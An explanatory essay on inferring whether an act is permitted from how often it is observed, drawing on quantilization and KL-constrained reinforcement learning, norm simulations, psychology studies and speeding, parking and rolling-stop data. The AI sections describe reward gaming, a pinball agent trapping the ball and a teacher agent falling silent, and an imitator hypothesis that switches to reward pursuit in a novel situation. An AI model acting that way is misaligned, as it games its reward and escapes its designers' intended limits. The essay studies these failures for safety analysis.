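A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, explains why this may still be acceptable. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. The library robot's designer would have to know that people often break the rule about the steps, and write that rule into the reward by hand. But a designer who turned to human behaviour to avoid listing the rules may not know which ones people often break.

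More exactly, Carey requires that the demonstrators' average loss from things the reward omits be at most some amount k. If the omitted things can only make matters worse, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected reward minus k/q. Suppose that sitting on the steps causes a loss of 1 each time and 30% of people sit there. Then k = 0.3, and with q = 0.1 the guarantee allows a loss of 3, although an agent that sat there every time would lose only 1. If the omitted things can also make matters better without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

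Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and reward-maximising agents on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, moving a hopping robot and playing video pinball. He deliberately gave the agents rewards that differed from what he wanted. In pinball, for example, an agent could run up a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which he counted against it. The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks, but only one, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. On pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. They had to learn from a limited number of recordings, and Carey notes that errors in learning can undermine the guarantee.

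MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q applies separately to each choice. If people break a rule 5% of the time, independently on each occasion, they would break it ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could break the rule up to 50% of the time, and at that limit it would break it ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

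### Staying close to an imitation of people

The quantilizer's limit is defined relative to the actual distribution of human behaviour, but in practice an agent usually has only a model learned from examples. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learners that must keep a small KL divergence from such a model. They wrote that all the leading language models of the time used a constraint of this kind. A quantilizer also satisfies one, because it makes no act more than 1/q times as probable, so its KL divergence from its starting distribution is at most ln(1/q), or about 2.3 for q = 0.1.

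Divergence depends on the order in which two distributions are compared. Training an imitator on human behaviour makes people's divergence from the imitator small, but safety requires the agent's divergence from people to be small. Suppose people never set off the fire alarm as a joke, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because the agent sometimes does something they never do.

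Cohen and colleagues prove that more data need not drive the imitator's one in a thousand towards zero in unfamiliar situations. Suppose one hypothesis is that people never touch the alarm, and another is that they never touch it until the library first opens on a Sunday, and from then on do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both predict the same behaviour until that Sunday, so no earlier observation can favour one over the other, just as no count could distinguish low demand from a prohibition. An imitator that favours simple hypotheses gives the second one less weight, but only by an amount that depends on how much longer it takes to state.

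When the library opens on a Sunday, the agent can switch to pursuing its reward with a modest, one-off increase in divergence. This increase depends mainly on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, so the paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the unmodified model playing the student. The agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies were, and its total divergence from the unmodified model over the conversation was capped at either 10 or 20. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student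 counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added little divergence.

A limit of 10 is roughly enough for an agent to settle on behaviour that the model would produce in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was within the limit when measured against the model but would exceed it if measured against people. They did not measure any human conversations, so this is an inference. They also concede that the experiment did not test one step of the theory, which is that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple. But the tighter limit did not preserve good teaching. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model's teaching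 to that of the agents with a limit of 10 in about 85% of cases.

Their proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remaining probability for asking a person for help. If the set contains the true model, an agent is at least as close to people's actual behaviour as it is to the pessimistic imitator. In the library, an agent that could not tell whether people would ever use the emergency exit would tend to ask the librarian. When Cohen and colleagues published the idea, nobody knew how to build a practical version.

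Even a perfect imitator would protect only against acts that the people it imitates do not commit. Cohen and colleagues assume that the designer can trust those people to avoid the particular outcomes the designer wants to prevent. A designer could not trust visitors who sit on the library steps to follow the rule against sitting there.

### Conformers and norm recognisers

An agent can pay attention to what people say about behaviour as well as to what they do. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) built this into simulated societies in *Normal = Normative?*. They treated a norm as behaviour that spreads because commands and beliefs about it spread, not just as a regular pattern of behaviour. Agents moved among several social settings until a barrier confined them to one. Those with a component for recognising norms could then form new norms that did not depend on which actions were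 most frequent.

Bradford's *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)* replicates a version of the model from a 2014 book. The model has two kinds of agent. Conformers have no memory and copy the most common action in their current setting. Norm recognisers accept an action as a norm only after the share of agents they have seen performing it exceeds a personal threshold and the combined strength of the messages they receive about it, which fades with time, reaches a certain level. Once they have accepted a norm, they follow it whatever the others do.

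A conformer at the library steps would sit down as soon as sitting was the most common choice. A norm recogniser could stay off the steps if it had already accepted a norm of doing so, but it might never accept one. Bradford's agents have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 70%. If only 40% of people stay off the steps, the agents with thresholds above 40%, about three in seven, will never recognise the norm, however many messages they receive.

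In the original model, norm recognisers are better than conformers at converging on a shared action. Bradford doubts how much this proves, because the recognisers converge on the one action available in all four of the model's settings. Each setting also has two actions of its own. One of the original examples of an action available everywhere is standing in line, but people normally queue in order to do something else, so a society that only queued would no longer have different settings. In Bradford's version, agents send messages only about their own current action, so a more frequent action also generates more messages, and the evidence from messages partly repeats the evidence from behaviour.

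Agents built on language models can discuss norms in ordinary sentences. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), simulated agents established norms against smoking indoors and in favour of being quiet in public and tipping after meals in all five runs. These norms emerged through the agents' conversations and recorded thoughts, and descriptive norms were harder to establish than injunctive ones. The models' training data presumably included text about tipping and smoking, so the agents may not have learned much from one another. NormGym avoids this problem by using arbitrary norms that a model could not have learned in training.

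Oldenburg and Tan found that their agents could settle on shared norms without conversation or penalties, but many of those norms served no purpose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that when norms that agents develop among themselves govern access to shared resources, they may create hierarchies or forms of discrimination that are hard to detect. In a library with several robots, one might avoid a chair by chance and the others might copy that robot. A newcomer counting uses would then find that no robot takes the chair, although no rule forbids it.

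## What people infer from how often they see something done

People who don't know the rules also judge what is acceptable by what others do. Eriksson and Strimling (2015) explain that this can make sense because it is usually wise to avoid disapproval, and what most people do is some evidence of what they approve of. Psychologists have studied this inference in adults with games, surveys and short stories, and in children with unfamiliar actions. They have mostly asked about morality or approval and seldom about permission, so their results apply only indirectly to someone who wants to know whether a library allows something.

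### Common acts and moral acts

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common selfish and altruistic acts were. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes the set-up. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit. After every round, the participants judged whether the players' choices were right or wrong, and whether the players should lose some of their winnings because of those choices.

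In a public goods game, participants thought it better to invest the money than to keep it. But they judged either choice to be more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it than when few did. The frequency of selfishness also affected how willing they were to spend their own money penalising it. The game has no rule against keeping the money, so participants presumably knew that both choices were allowed, yet how common a choice was still changed their opinion of it.

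Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people associate "common" with "moral" even without thinking about a particular act. The association was strong in an implicit association test, which measures how readily people sort words when two concepts share a response key. In further experiments, participants tended to infer that common behaviour was approved of and that approved behaviour was common. They also tended to confuse commonness with approval in memory tasks.

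Both habits could distort a newcomer's count. Someone who already believes the library forbids sitting on the steps may assume that few people do it, and stop looking. Someone who watched people sit there in May may remember in June only that sitting there is fine, not how many people they saw, and so have no count to correct.

The link also appears in surveys. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) used data from the European Values Study, in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was common tended to find it more justified than other people did. Each person also tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were more common. Both links were somewhat stronger among less religious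 people, who may have more need for guidance from outside religion. But the survey cannot show which belief came first. Someone who cheats on their taxes has a motive to believe both that everyone does it and that it is harmless.

For everyday behaviour, how common people think something is and how appropriate they consider it are very strongly linked. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours, such as eating, singing and arguing, in 10 situations, including a library, a funeral and a job interview. Across the 150 combinations, average ratings of how common and how appropriate the behaviour was correlated at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers note that norms may affect what people do, and that what people do may affect what they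 consider appropriate.

The same survey suggests that people sometimes think something is improper when it is rare only because few people want to do it. Participants said whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Reading a newspaper at the cinema fell into the last group. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but comparatively harsh about behaviour that lacked sense in its situation. This harshness almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for how common each behaviour was. People in these societies may think it improper to read a newspaper at the cinema because hardly anyone does it, though it is more likely rare because the room is dark.

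### How far people change their minds

In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 2,671 participants recruited online. The participants read short scenarios about behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. In five of the studies, they rated each behaviour, took a break to answer trivia questions, learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario were doing it, and then rated it again.

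The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, pooled across those five studies. It covers only undesirable behaviours, because participants had rated the desirable ones so highly at the start that those ratings had little room to rise.

| Rating | After learning that 80% did it | After learning that 20% did it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people would think it | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
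| How moral the participant thought it | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely the participant was to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Participants changed their beliefs about other people's opinions much more than they changed their own opinions. This is reasonable, because someone who finds out that most of their colleagues steal lunches learns something about what those colleagues think of stealing, but very little about whether it is acceptable.

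The effect also depended on the kind of behaviour. Cristina Bicchieri's theory holds that people follow social norms only if they expect others to, whereas their moral norms and personal preferences don't depend on what others do. As the theory predicts, the percentages affected participants' beliefs about approval more for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for harms, such as stealing. But the difference was only about six points on a 100-point scale, and participants thought even stealing was more approved of when 80% of people did it. Contrary to the theory, the percentages had about as much effect for preferences, such as wearing socks with sandals, as for fairness.

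The 80% figure changed beliefs about approval about five times as much as the 20% figure did. Counting can produce the same asymmetry if the observer expects only moderate compliance. Suppose that 40% of people would do something if it were permitted, and that a prohibition would stop half of them. If four out of five people do it, the odds that it is permitted rise twelvefold, but if one in five does it, they fall by only about 37%. If a prohibition would stop 95% of them instead, even one in five doing it would nearly triple the odds, because that many violations would be unlikely.

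This comparison is loose because participants rated approval rather than permission. A simpler explanation is that participants expected few people to do undesirable things, so the 20% figure hardly surprised them. Consistent with this, those who had expected a behaviour to be common responded less to the 80% figure and more to the 20% figure.

### Ten people or one person ten times

Ten readers who each sit on a chair once count as the same number of uses as one reader who sits there ten times. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, tested whether people treat these two cases alike. Their 144 participants read about Noah, a student who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In Qrita, for example, he sees a woman wearing sunglasses at the bus stop every day. In one version of the story it is always the same woman, and in the other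 it is a different woman each day.

Each participant read 24 such stories about good, neutral and bad behaviours, half in each version, and answered questions about each story on a four-point scale. The table shows the share of answers in the upper half of the scale.

| Question | Ten people, once each | One person, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Are others in the city likely to do it? | 70.9% | 44.5% |
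| Would they find it morally acceptable? | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Would you find it morally acceptable? | 64.2% | 61.2% |

The number of people affected beliefs about what others do the most and participants' own moral judgements the least. The effect on moral judgements was statistically significant only for neutral behaviours. Endress and Ahmed suggest this is because people already have firm opinions about good and bad acts. This may also help explain why Deutchman and colleagues found almost no change in personal judgements of familiar misdeeds, while Lindstrom and colleagues' participants were more open to influence when they faced unfamiliar choices in a laboratory game.

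Whether a behaviour was good or bad affected people's answers more than how many people did it. When asked if the locals would find a behaviour acceptable, people answered favourably 94% of the time for good behaviours and 28% of the time for bad ones. That 66-point gap is much wider than the ten-point gap between the two versions of the story.

Endress and Ahmed compared their participants with an ideal observer, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. This observer wants to know whether a behaviour is typical of a city or peculiar to a few exceptional people, and assumes that anyone who has done it once is disposed to do it again. After seeing a woman in sunglasses on Monday, the observer learns nothing more from seeing her in them on Tuesday, but does learn something from seeing another woman in them. If T different people show the behaviour, the odds that it is typical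 are multiplied by

Λ = 1/((1 − ε)β/α + ε)ᵀ

Here ε is the share of exceptional people, who show the behaviour with probability α. Ordinary people also show it with probability α if it is typical of the city, and with a lower probability β if it is not. If one person in ten is exceptional and α is four times β, each new person seen doing it roughly triples the odds that it is typical. Seeing ten different people do it multiplies the odds by about 76,000, while seeing one person do it ten times only triples them.

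A newcomer to the reading room should make the same correction. With 95% compliance, each use of a chair multiplied the odds of permission by 20, but that calculation treated the uses as independent. Suppose instead that 5% of readers always ignore prohibitions and the rest always obey them. Ten sittings by one reader then multiply the odds by only 20 in total, because after the first sitting the newcomer already knows that either the chair is permitted or this reader ignores prohibitions. Counting sittings would make the librarian's chair the busiest in the room, even though only one person sits in it.

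Endress and Ahmed's stories always included ten sightings, so the experiment cannot show whether one person seen ten times is more convincing than one person seen once. In a real library, repetition could also provide evidence that their model leaves out. If the librarian sees the same reader on the steps every day and never objects, the newcomer learns little more about the reader but may learn that the librarian allows it.

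People also consider which group the others belong to. Endress and Ahmed's participants were somewhat more likely to expect a behaviour from locals of the same gender as the person Noah saw than from locals in general. In Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a fictional character to regard behaviours common in the character's own group as particularly moral, but how common a behaviour was in another group did not affect their answers.

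### What children infer from a single act

By the age of four, children infer what people ought to do from what people do, according to work by Roberts and colleagues that Deutchman and colleagues cite. Deutchman and colleagues also cite their own finding that by the age of six, information about how common a behaviour is affects children's beliefs about whether others approve of it.

Three-year-olds may infer a norm after seeing an act only once. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that children of this age did so even though the adult they watched had not suggested, in words or behaviour, that there was a norm. The children, whom Schmidt and colleagues call "promiscuous normativists", then enforced the norm when other people "broke" it.

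Earlier experimenters had given children several hints at once when introducing a new action. They used phrases such as "this is the way it goes", adopted a teaching manner, and acted as if the action were of a familiar kind. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* left out the phrases and varied the other two hints separately. As its title indicates, children could infer a norm without being taught one. Paulus and Schmidt write in *The early development of the normative mind* that three-year-olds tend to infer rules from minimal evidence, such as someone acting intentionally.

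So children seem to rely on whether an adult acted deliberately, and perhaps on the adult's manner, rather than on how often people do something. A simple tally leaves this out, because it counts a reader who trips and lands on the reserved chair the same as one who looks at the card, shrugs and sits down.

Even younger children object when someone departs from what the children have learned. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught toddlers a simple game-like action, and the toddlers corrected others who did it differently. These corrections may not show that the toddlers believed in a general rule. According to Schmidt and colleagues, children in their first three years seem to notice only what particular people, such as their parents, expect of them. A toddler may therefore be correcting a playmate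 for not playing "our" game.

The three-year-olds also infer more than permission. If most people obey the rules, one deliberate act is good evidence that the act is allowed. But a child who objects when someone else acts differently is treating the act as required, and one act is poor evidence of that.

Suppose a child sees an adult do one of twenty equally useful things with an unfamiliar object. The chance of seeing that particular action is one in twenty if people are free to choose, and also if a rule requires one of the actions but the child has no idea which. The child can therefore infer which action a rule would require, but not whether there is a rule. If a second adult independently does the same thing, the odds of a rule rise twentyfold, assuming everyone would obey it.

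A child who believes in a rule after seeing an act once must be relying on something other than frequency, perhaps a general expectation that adults do things for a reason or in the proper way. That expectation may be useful to a child, since adults have rules for cutlery, shoes and crossing the road. In the reading room, a newcomer with the same expectation could see one reader take off a coat before sitting down, and then scold the next reader for keeping theirs on.

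### Whether the inference is right

People clearly make the inference, but these experiments don't show how often it is correct. Measuring that would require a real rule for participants to discover. Noah's cities are imaginary, and the public goods game had no rule about keeping the money.

The survey of 90 societies comes closer, because funerals and libraries do have norms. If people know how common each behaviour is, the correlation of 0.84 means that commonness is usually a good guide to what they consider appropriate. But the survey recorded only how common people thought each behaviour was and did not observe what they did. Since people also tend to assume that approved behaviour is common, some of the correlation may come from the same habit of linking commonness with approval whose reliability is in question.

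Andreas Olsson, who led the public goods research, told Karolinska Institutet that the idea that common behaviour must be right rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". His objection applies to treating commonness as proof that something is right. It applies less to treating commonness as evidence of what other people approve of, because their approval is also a fact. Deutchman and colleagues' participants mostly treated it as evidence of approval.

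Psychologists also disagree about why the number of people doing something influences others. Lindstrom and colleagues could explain their results with an established model of conformity. Endress and Ahmed doubt that conformity explains theirs, because the participants never met the people in the stories and did not assume that what one person did was typical. They think people treat a majority as a source of information, and cite studies in which people abandon the majority's choice when they have a better source. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the library steps. A newcomer who was looking for information should stop relying on the crowd once the librarian states the rule, while one who was conforming may still think it is fine to sit there.

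Asking people whether something is allowed also adds little to seeing how often it is done if they judge by frequency too. Suppose the newcomer sees dozens of people sitting on the steps and asks one of them whether it is allowed. If that person is also judging by the number of people sitting there, a "yes" adds no evidence beyond what the newcomer has already seen. Asking ten more would not help much, since they have all been looking at the same steps.

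## Acts that are common and forbidden

Most people who want to sit on the library steps ignore the rule against it. A newcomer who sees them sitting there and assumes that most people obey prohibitions will therefore be confident, wrongly, that it is allowed.

### Thirty people on the steps

Suppose 100 people pause at the steps and 30 of them sit down. If sitting were permitted, 40 would sit (d = 0.4), so the prohibition stops only a quarter of those who want to sit (c = 0.25).

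For a newcomer who assumes 95% compliance, each sitting and each unused opportunity counts for as much as it did with the ordinary chair. Together, the 30 sittings and 70 unused opportunities multiply the odds of permission by

20³⁰ × 0.612⁷⁰ ≈ 10²⁴

A second newcomer, who knows that compliance is 25%, expects people to sit on 30% of opportunities if sitting is forbidden, which matches the observed rate. Each sitting multiplies the odds that sitting is permitted by 1.33, and each unused opportunity multiplies them by 0.86, for a combined factor of about 0.12. Starting from even odds, the first newcomer is practically certain that sitting is permitted, while the second puts the probability at about 10%.

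The table shows how the same behaviour multiplies the odds of permission under four assumptions about compliance.

| Assumed compliance | 30 sit in 100 opportunities | 300 sit in 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴¹ |
| 80% | 94 million | 10⁸⁰ |
| 50% | 1.9 | 710 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

More data makes the first newcomer's error worse. This newcomer uses Bayes' theorem to compare only two explanations, that the use is permitted and occurs 40% of the time, or that it is forbidden and occurs 2% of the time. The real rate of 30% is much closer to the first, so each further opportunity multiplies the odds of permission by about 1.7 on average. The newcomer can avoid this error without knowing the compliance rate precisely. With demand fixed at 40%, any assumed compliance rate below about 47% leads to the right conclusion in the long run.

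### How often people break rules

Compliance with some familiar prohibitions is little higher than 25%. Cope, Allred and Morsell (1991), in *Signs as deterrents of illegal parking*, monitored parking spaces for disabled people. When only markings on the ground identified the spaces, 69.3% of the 102 vehicles parked in them were there illegally. Vertical signs reduced this to 57.3%, and it rose to 68.7% after the signs were removed. Adding a message to the signs that concerned citizens were watching the spaces reduced it to 27.1%.

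These figures leave out the drivers who saw the space and drove on, so they don't measure compliance. Suppose that in one month 1,000 drivers without a permit would like to use a space, 70 of them do so, and 30 permit holders also park there. Then 70% of the parked cars are there illegally, although 93% of the drivers without a permit obeyed the rule. A newcomer who counts only parked cars will mostly see violations, and could easily conclude that the space is open to everyone.

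The unit of measurement also affects how common a violation appears. *Effects of environmental design and police enforcement on violations* (Suarez de Balcazar, Fawcett and Balcazar, 1988) recorded the share of time intervals in which cars were parked illegally, so a car that stayed all afternoon counted for more than one that stopped for two minutes. Upright signs reduced this share immediately, and a large police campaign also reduced violations. *Deterring Unauthorized Use of Handicapped Spaces*, a summary from RTCIL at the University of Kansas, concludes that signs are necessary but not sufficient, and recommends combining them with enforcement.

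An observer may also mistake a permitted use for a violation. In *Walking on eggshells*, a study of disabled people's encounters in these spaces, a man called Amir describes strangers demanding to know why he has parked there. His wheelchair is folded in the boot, so he looks like someone who doesn't need the space.

Speeding is easier to measure because a counter in the road can record the speed of every passing vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) cover 598 million vehicles passing 78 counters in 2024. The counters are on stretches without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras, where drivers can choose their speed. The table gives the results for cars.

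| Type of road | Limit (mph) | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with a 30 mph limit | 30 | 43% | 4% | 30 |
| Single carriageways at the national limit | 60 | 9% | 1% | 51 |
| Motorways | 70 | 44% | 7% | 68 |

A violation rate, r, limits how high compliance can be even when demand, d, is unknown. Compliance is 1 − r/d, and d cannot exceed 1, so compliance cannot exceed 1 − r. On the 30 mph roads it was therefore at most 57%, and lower if some drivers did not want to exceed the limit. At a few sites in England with a 20 mph limit, 76% of cars exceeded it, so compliance was at most 24%. The Department for Transport warns that those sites are not typical of 20 mph roads, because they tend to be through routes rather than quiet residential streets.

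Cars on single carriageways averaged 51 mph, so probably few drivers wanted to go faster than the 60 mph limit. The 9% figure there therefore doesn't show that drivers take that limit more seriously. The problem is clearer with lorries. Only 2% of articulated lorries broke their 60 mph limit on motorways, but the law requires lorries to carry a device that holds them to 56 mph, so most of them can't speed there.

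Surveys give higher figures because they count people rather than occasions. According to Road Safety GB's *Number of drivers given points for speeding at its highest*, 61% of drivers in one survey admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the previous year. Carscoops' *Speeding Is The New Normal* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans exceed the speed limit. Such surveys count someone who speeds once a year the same as someone who speeds every day, so their figures cannot be used to get the compliance rate for the newcomer's calculation.

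### Doing what one believes is wrong

People who break a rule don't necessarily approve of breaking it. In polling reported in Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike*, 55% of drivers said Britain has a culture of speeding, yet 86% supported measures against excessive speeding. Some of that 86% may have been thinking only of people who drive much faster than they do.

Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, observe that people sometimes do things they believe are wrong, such as eating meat or downloading films illegally. To choose behaviours for their experiments, they asked 99 people online to rate either how immoral various acts were or how often they did them, on scales from 0 to 100. Of the 16 acts chosen, speeding ranked fourth for immorality, with a score of 47, and seventh for frequency, with a score of 34, above the average for the group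 on both.

Speeding was an exception, however. Across the 16 acts, the average ratings for frequency and immorality correlate at −0.87, so the acts people did most often were usually the ones rated least immoral. This supports using frequency to judge what people disapprove of, even among acts chosen for being mildly wrong. The correlation is weaker evidence about whether individuals act against their own beliefs, because different people gave the two ratings.

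In the first experiment, 302 participants read about people such as Sam, who often speeds. In some versions Sam believes that speeding is wrong, in others he believes that it isn't, and the rest don't mention his beliefs. Participants judged his speeding more wrong when he believed it was wrong, although they thought better of his character. They judged it no less wrong when he believed it was fine than when his beliefs weren't mentioned.

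Behaviour can reveal a person's belief that an act is forbidden. Someone who sits on the steps while watching the door for the librarian probably thinks there is a rule against sitting there.

Drivers also copy each other, so their violations are not independent evidence about the limit. In a 2024 survey quoted by the Department for Transport, 39% of people who admitted speeding on motorways said one reason was that they were driving at the speed of other road users.

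### Rolling stops

Engineers can deliberately build a common violation into a machine. American drivers must come to a full stop at an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, even if the junction is empty. Many only slow down, which is called a rolling stop. In October 2020, Tesla sent owners testing its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving Beta, a software update that let their cars make rolling stops.

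*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a function that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions were met. The conditions included that the owner had switched the function on, that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and that the car had detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

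The rolling stop was therefore a programmed function that could be turned on or off, not a habit the software had learned from human driving. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with another update. The company knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function. Tesla had treated a common violation as acceptable under certain conditions, but the case does not show a machine inferring permission from how often people commit a violation.

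A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the system. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could fail to stop completely at junctions, drive straight on from a turn-only lane, and break speed limits. The list of faults alone does not show whether engineers programmed any of this behaviour or the software learned it from human driving. The difference matters for repairs, because Tesla could remove the rolling stop by disabling one function, but a system trained to imitate drivers might have no separate function to disable. Its designers would first have to notice the behaviour, then change the training or add the rule by hand.

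### Estimating compliance

The most direct fix is to measure compliance instead of assuming it, by comparing current behavior with records from before the prohibition, which show the demand. If 40% of people sat on the library steps before the prohibition and 30% do now, it stops a quarter of those who want to sit. Changes in the law make this comparison possible on a large scale. For example, Wales introduced a default limit of 20 mph on many roads in 2023, and the Welsh Government has published data on speeds and compliance from July 2023 to September 2025. But this method requires knowing that a rule exists and when it began, and someone who already knows that sitting on the steps is prohibited doesn't need to infer it from how many people sit there.

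The newcomer could instead estimate compliance from a rule they already know, such as a sign against eating in the reading room. This is risky because compliance varies so much. On 30 mph roads, 43% of cars exceed the limit but only 4% exceed 40 mph. In Cope and colleagues' study, different signs reduced the share of vehicles parked illegally from about seven in ten to fewer than three in ten, although the rule about the parking spaces stayed the same.

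Penalty records are an unreliable measure of how common speeding is, because they also depend on how many drivers the police catch. Road Safety GB reports that the number of drivers receiving penalty points for speeding on roads other than motorways rose 38% between 2022 and 2025, from 678,367 to 939,519. Yet Department for Transport figures for 30 mph roads show that the share of cars breaking the limit fell from 47% in 2022 to 43% in 2024. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same years or roads.

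A newcomer who cannot measure compliance can still allow for being wrong about it. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a prohibition would stop 95% of people, and a 10% chance that it would stop only 25%. The 30 sittings on the steps then multiply the odds of permission by about 1.2 instead of 10²⁴, because a prohibition that stops only 25% of people would also explain the sittings well. Where the use really is permitted, the newcomer can still find strong evidence of it. If readers take an ordinary chair on 40 of 100 opportunities, the odds of permission rise nearly a hundredfold.

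All of this assumes the newcomer knows the demand. If they put it at 30% instead of 40%, they reach the wrong answer even with the correct compliance rate. They expect people to sit on 30% of opportunities if sitting is permitted and on 22.5% if it is forbidden, so seeing 30 sittings multiplies their odds of permission by about 4.5. A modest error about demand can reverse the conclusion when compliance is low, because permitted and forbidden uses then occur at similar rates, but it rarely matters when compliance is high and the rates are far apart.

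Low compliance also makes learning slow. If demand is 40% and both demand and compliance are known, it takes about 11 typical opportunities to become 99% sure that a use is forbidden at 95% compliance, and about 213 at 25%.

### When nobody is watching

Another repair is to compare how often people do something when someone who could enforce a rule is present and when no such person is there, since people have less reason to hide a permitted use. Suppose 30 of 100 people sit on the steps while the librarian is indoors, but only 5 of 100 do so while the librarian is standing at the entrance. This pattern is about 134,000 times as probable if the true rates are 30% and 5% as if people sit 17.5% of the time in both cases. The comparison assumes only that people want to sit equally often whether or not the librarian is there, so the newcomer doesn't need to know the demand or the compliance rate.

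Cope and colleagues' message sign told drivers that citizens were watching. This gave drivers without permits, but not permit holders, a reason to leave, and the illegal share of parked vehicles fell. The Department for Transport's figures exclude sites with speed cameras, so they cover only the unwatched case. Adding camera sites would show how much drivers slow down when a penalty is likely.

Comparing how often people do something when watched and when unwatched works only if the occasions are otherwise alike. On 30 mph roads, 56% of cars broke the limit at night and 42% did so during the day. The Department for Transport suggests that lighter traffic at night gives drivers more room to speed, so the difference may not be due to drivers feeling less observed in the dark. People also stop doing some permitted things when others are looking. A reader in a library might take their feet off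 a chair or stop humming because the librarian seems to disapprove, although no rule forbids either.

The test can also miss a real prohibition. Suppose a rule forbids sitting on the steps, but the librarian walks past every day without objecting. People will then sit there just as readily when the librarian is watching, and the newcomer, seeing no difference, would infer that sitting is allowed. Whether long tolerance can itself make an act permitted is a separate question.

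### When the rule changes

Counts can also be out of date. The Spanish Steps in Rome have long been a favourite resting place for tired tourists, according to DW's *Romans critical of Spanish Steps sitting ban* (2019). Years of counting people sitting there would have given overwhelming evidence that it was allowed, but the city banned it in the summer of 2019. ANSA's *Sitting on Rome's Spanish Steps banned* (2019) reported a fine of 250 euros, or up to 400 for anyone who dirtied or damaged the steps.

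Rome banned sitting on the Spanish Steps about a month before visitors visibly stopped doing it. Travel Market Report's *Rome Bans Tourists from Sitting on Spanish Steps* dates the new law to 8 July, but police began enforcing it only in early August. AFAR's *Rome Bans Sitting on the Spanish Steps* reports that on the Tuesday when enforcement began, the steps were nearly empty and officers blew whistles at anyone who tried to sit. The next day, an officer whistled at a Norwegian woman and her teenage sons who were just sitting down, as visitors had done for generations (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2019). Local opinion was no better a guide to what was allowed than behaviour was. DW quotes locals who called the new push to enforce the ban "foolishness".

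A newcomer who adds new observations to old ones will be slow to notice that an act has been banned. Suppose the old record covers 10,000 opportunities to sit on some steps, and people took 4,000 of them. The city then bans sitting, and the police keep everyone off the steps. If the newcomer assumes that people want to sit on 40% of opportunities and would obey a ban 95% of the time, more than 18,000 consecutive opportunities must go unused before the combined record stops favouring permission.

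The newcomer can avoid this by allowing for the chance that rules change. If a rule like this one changes about once in ten years, the chance that it changed last night is about one in 3,650. The odds that sitting is still permitted this morning then cannot be better than 3,649 to 1, however long the old record is, and 17 unused opportunities are enough to bring them below even. A simpler method is to give observations less weight as they age, though this also weakens old evidence about rules that have not changed.

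A newcomer this quick to see a change will also see changes that haven't happened. Seventeen people might pass without sitting because the steps are wet. The newcomer has to record the weather and anything else that affects how many people want to sit, and compare dry days only with other dry days.

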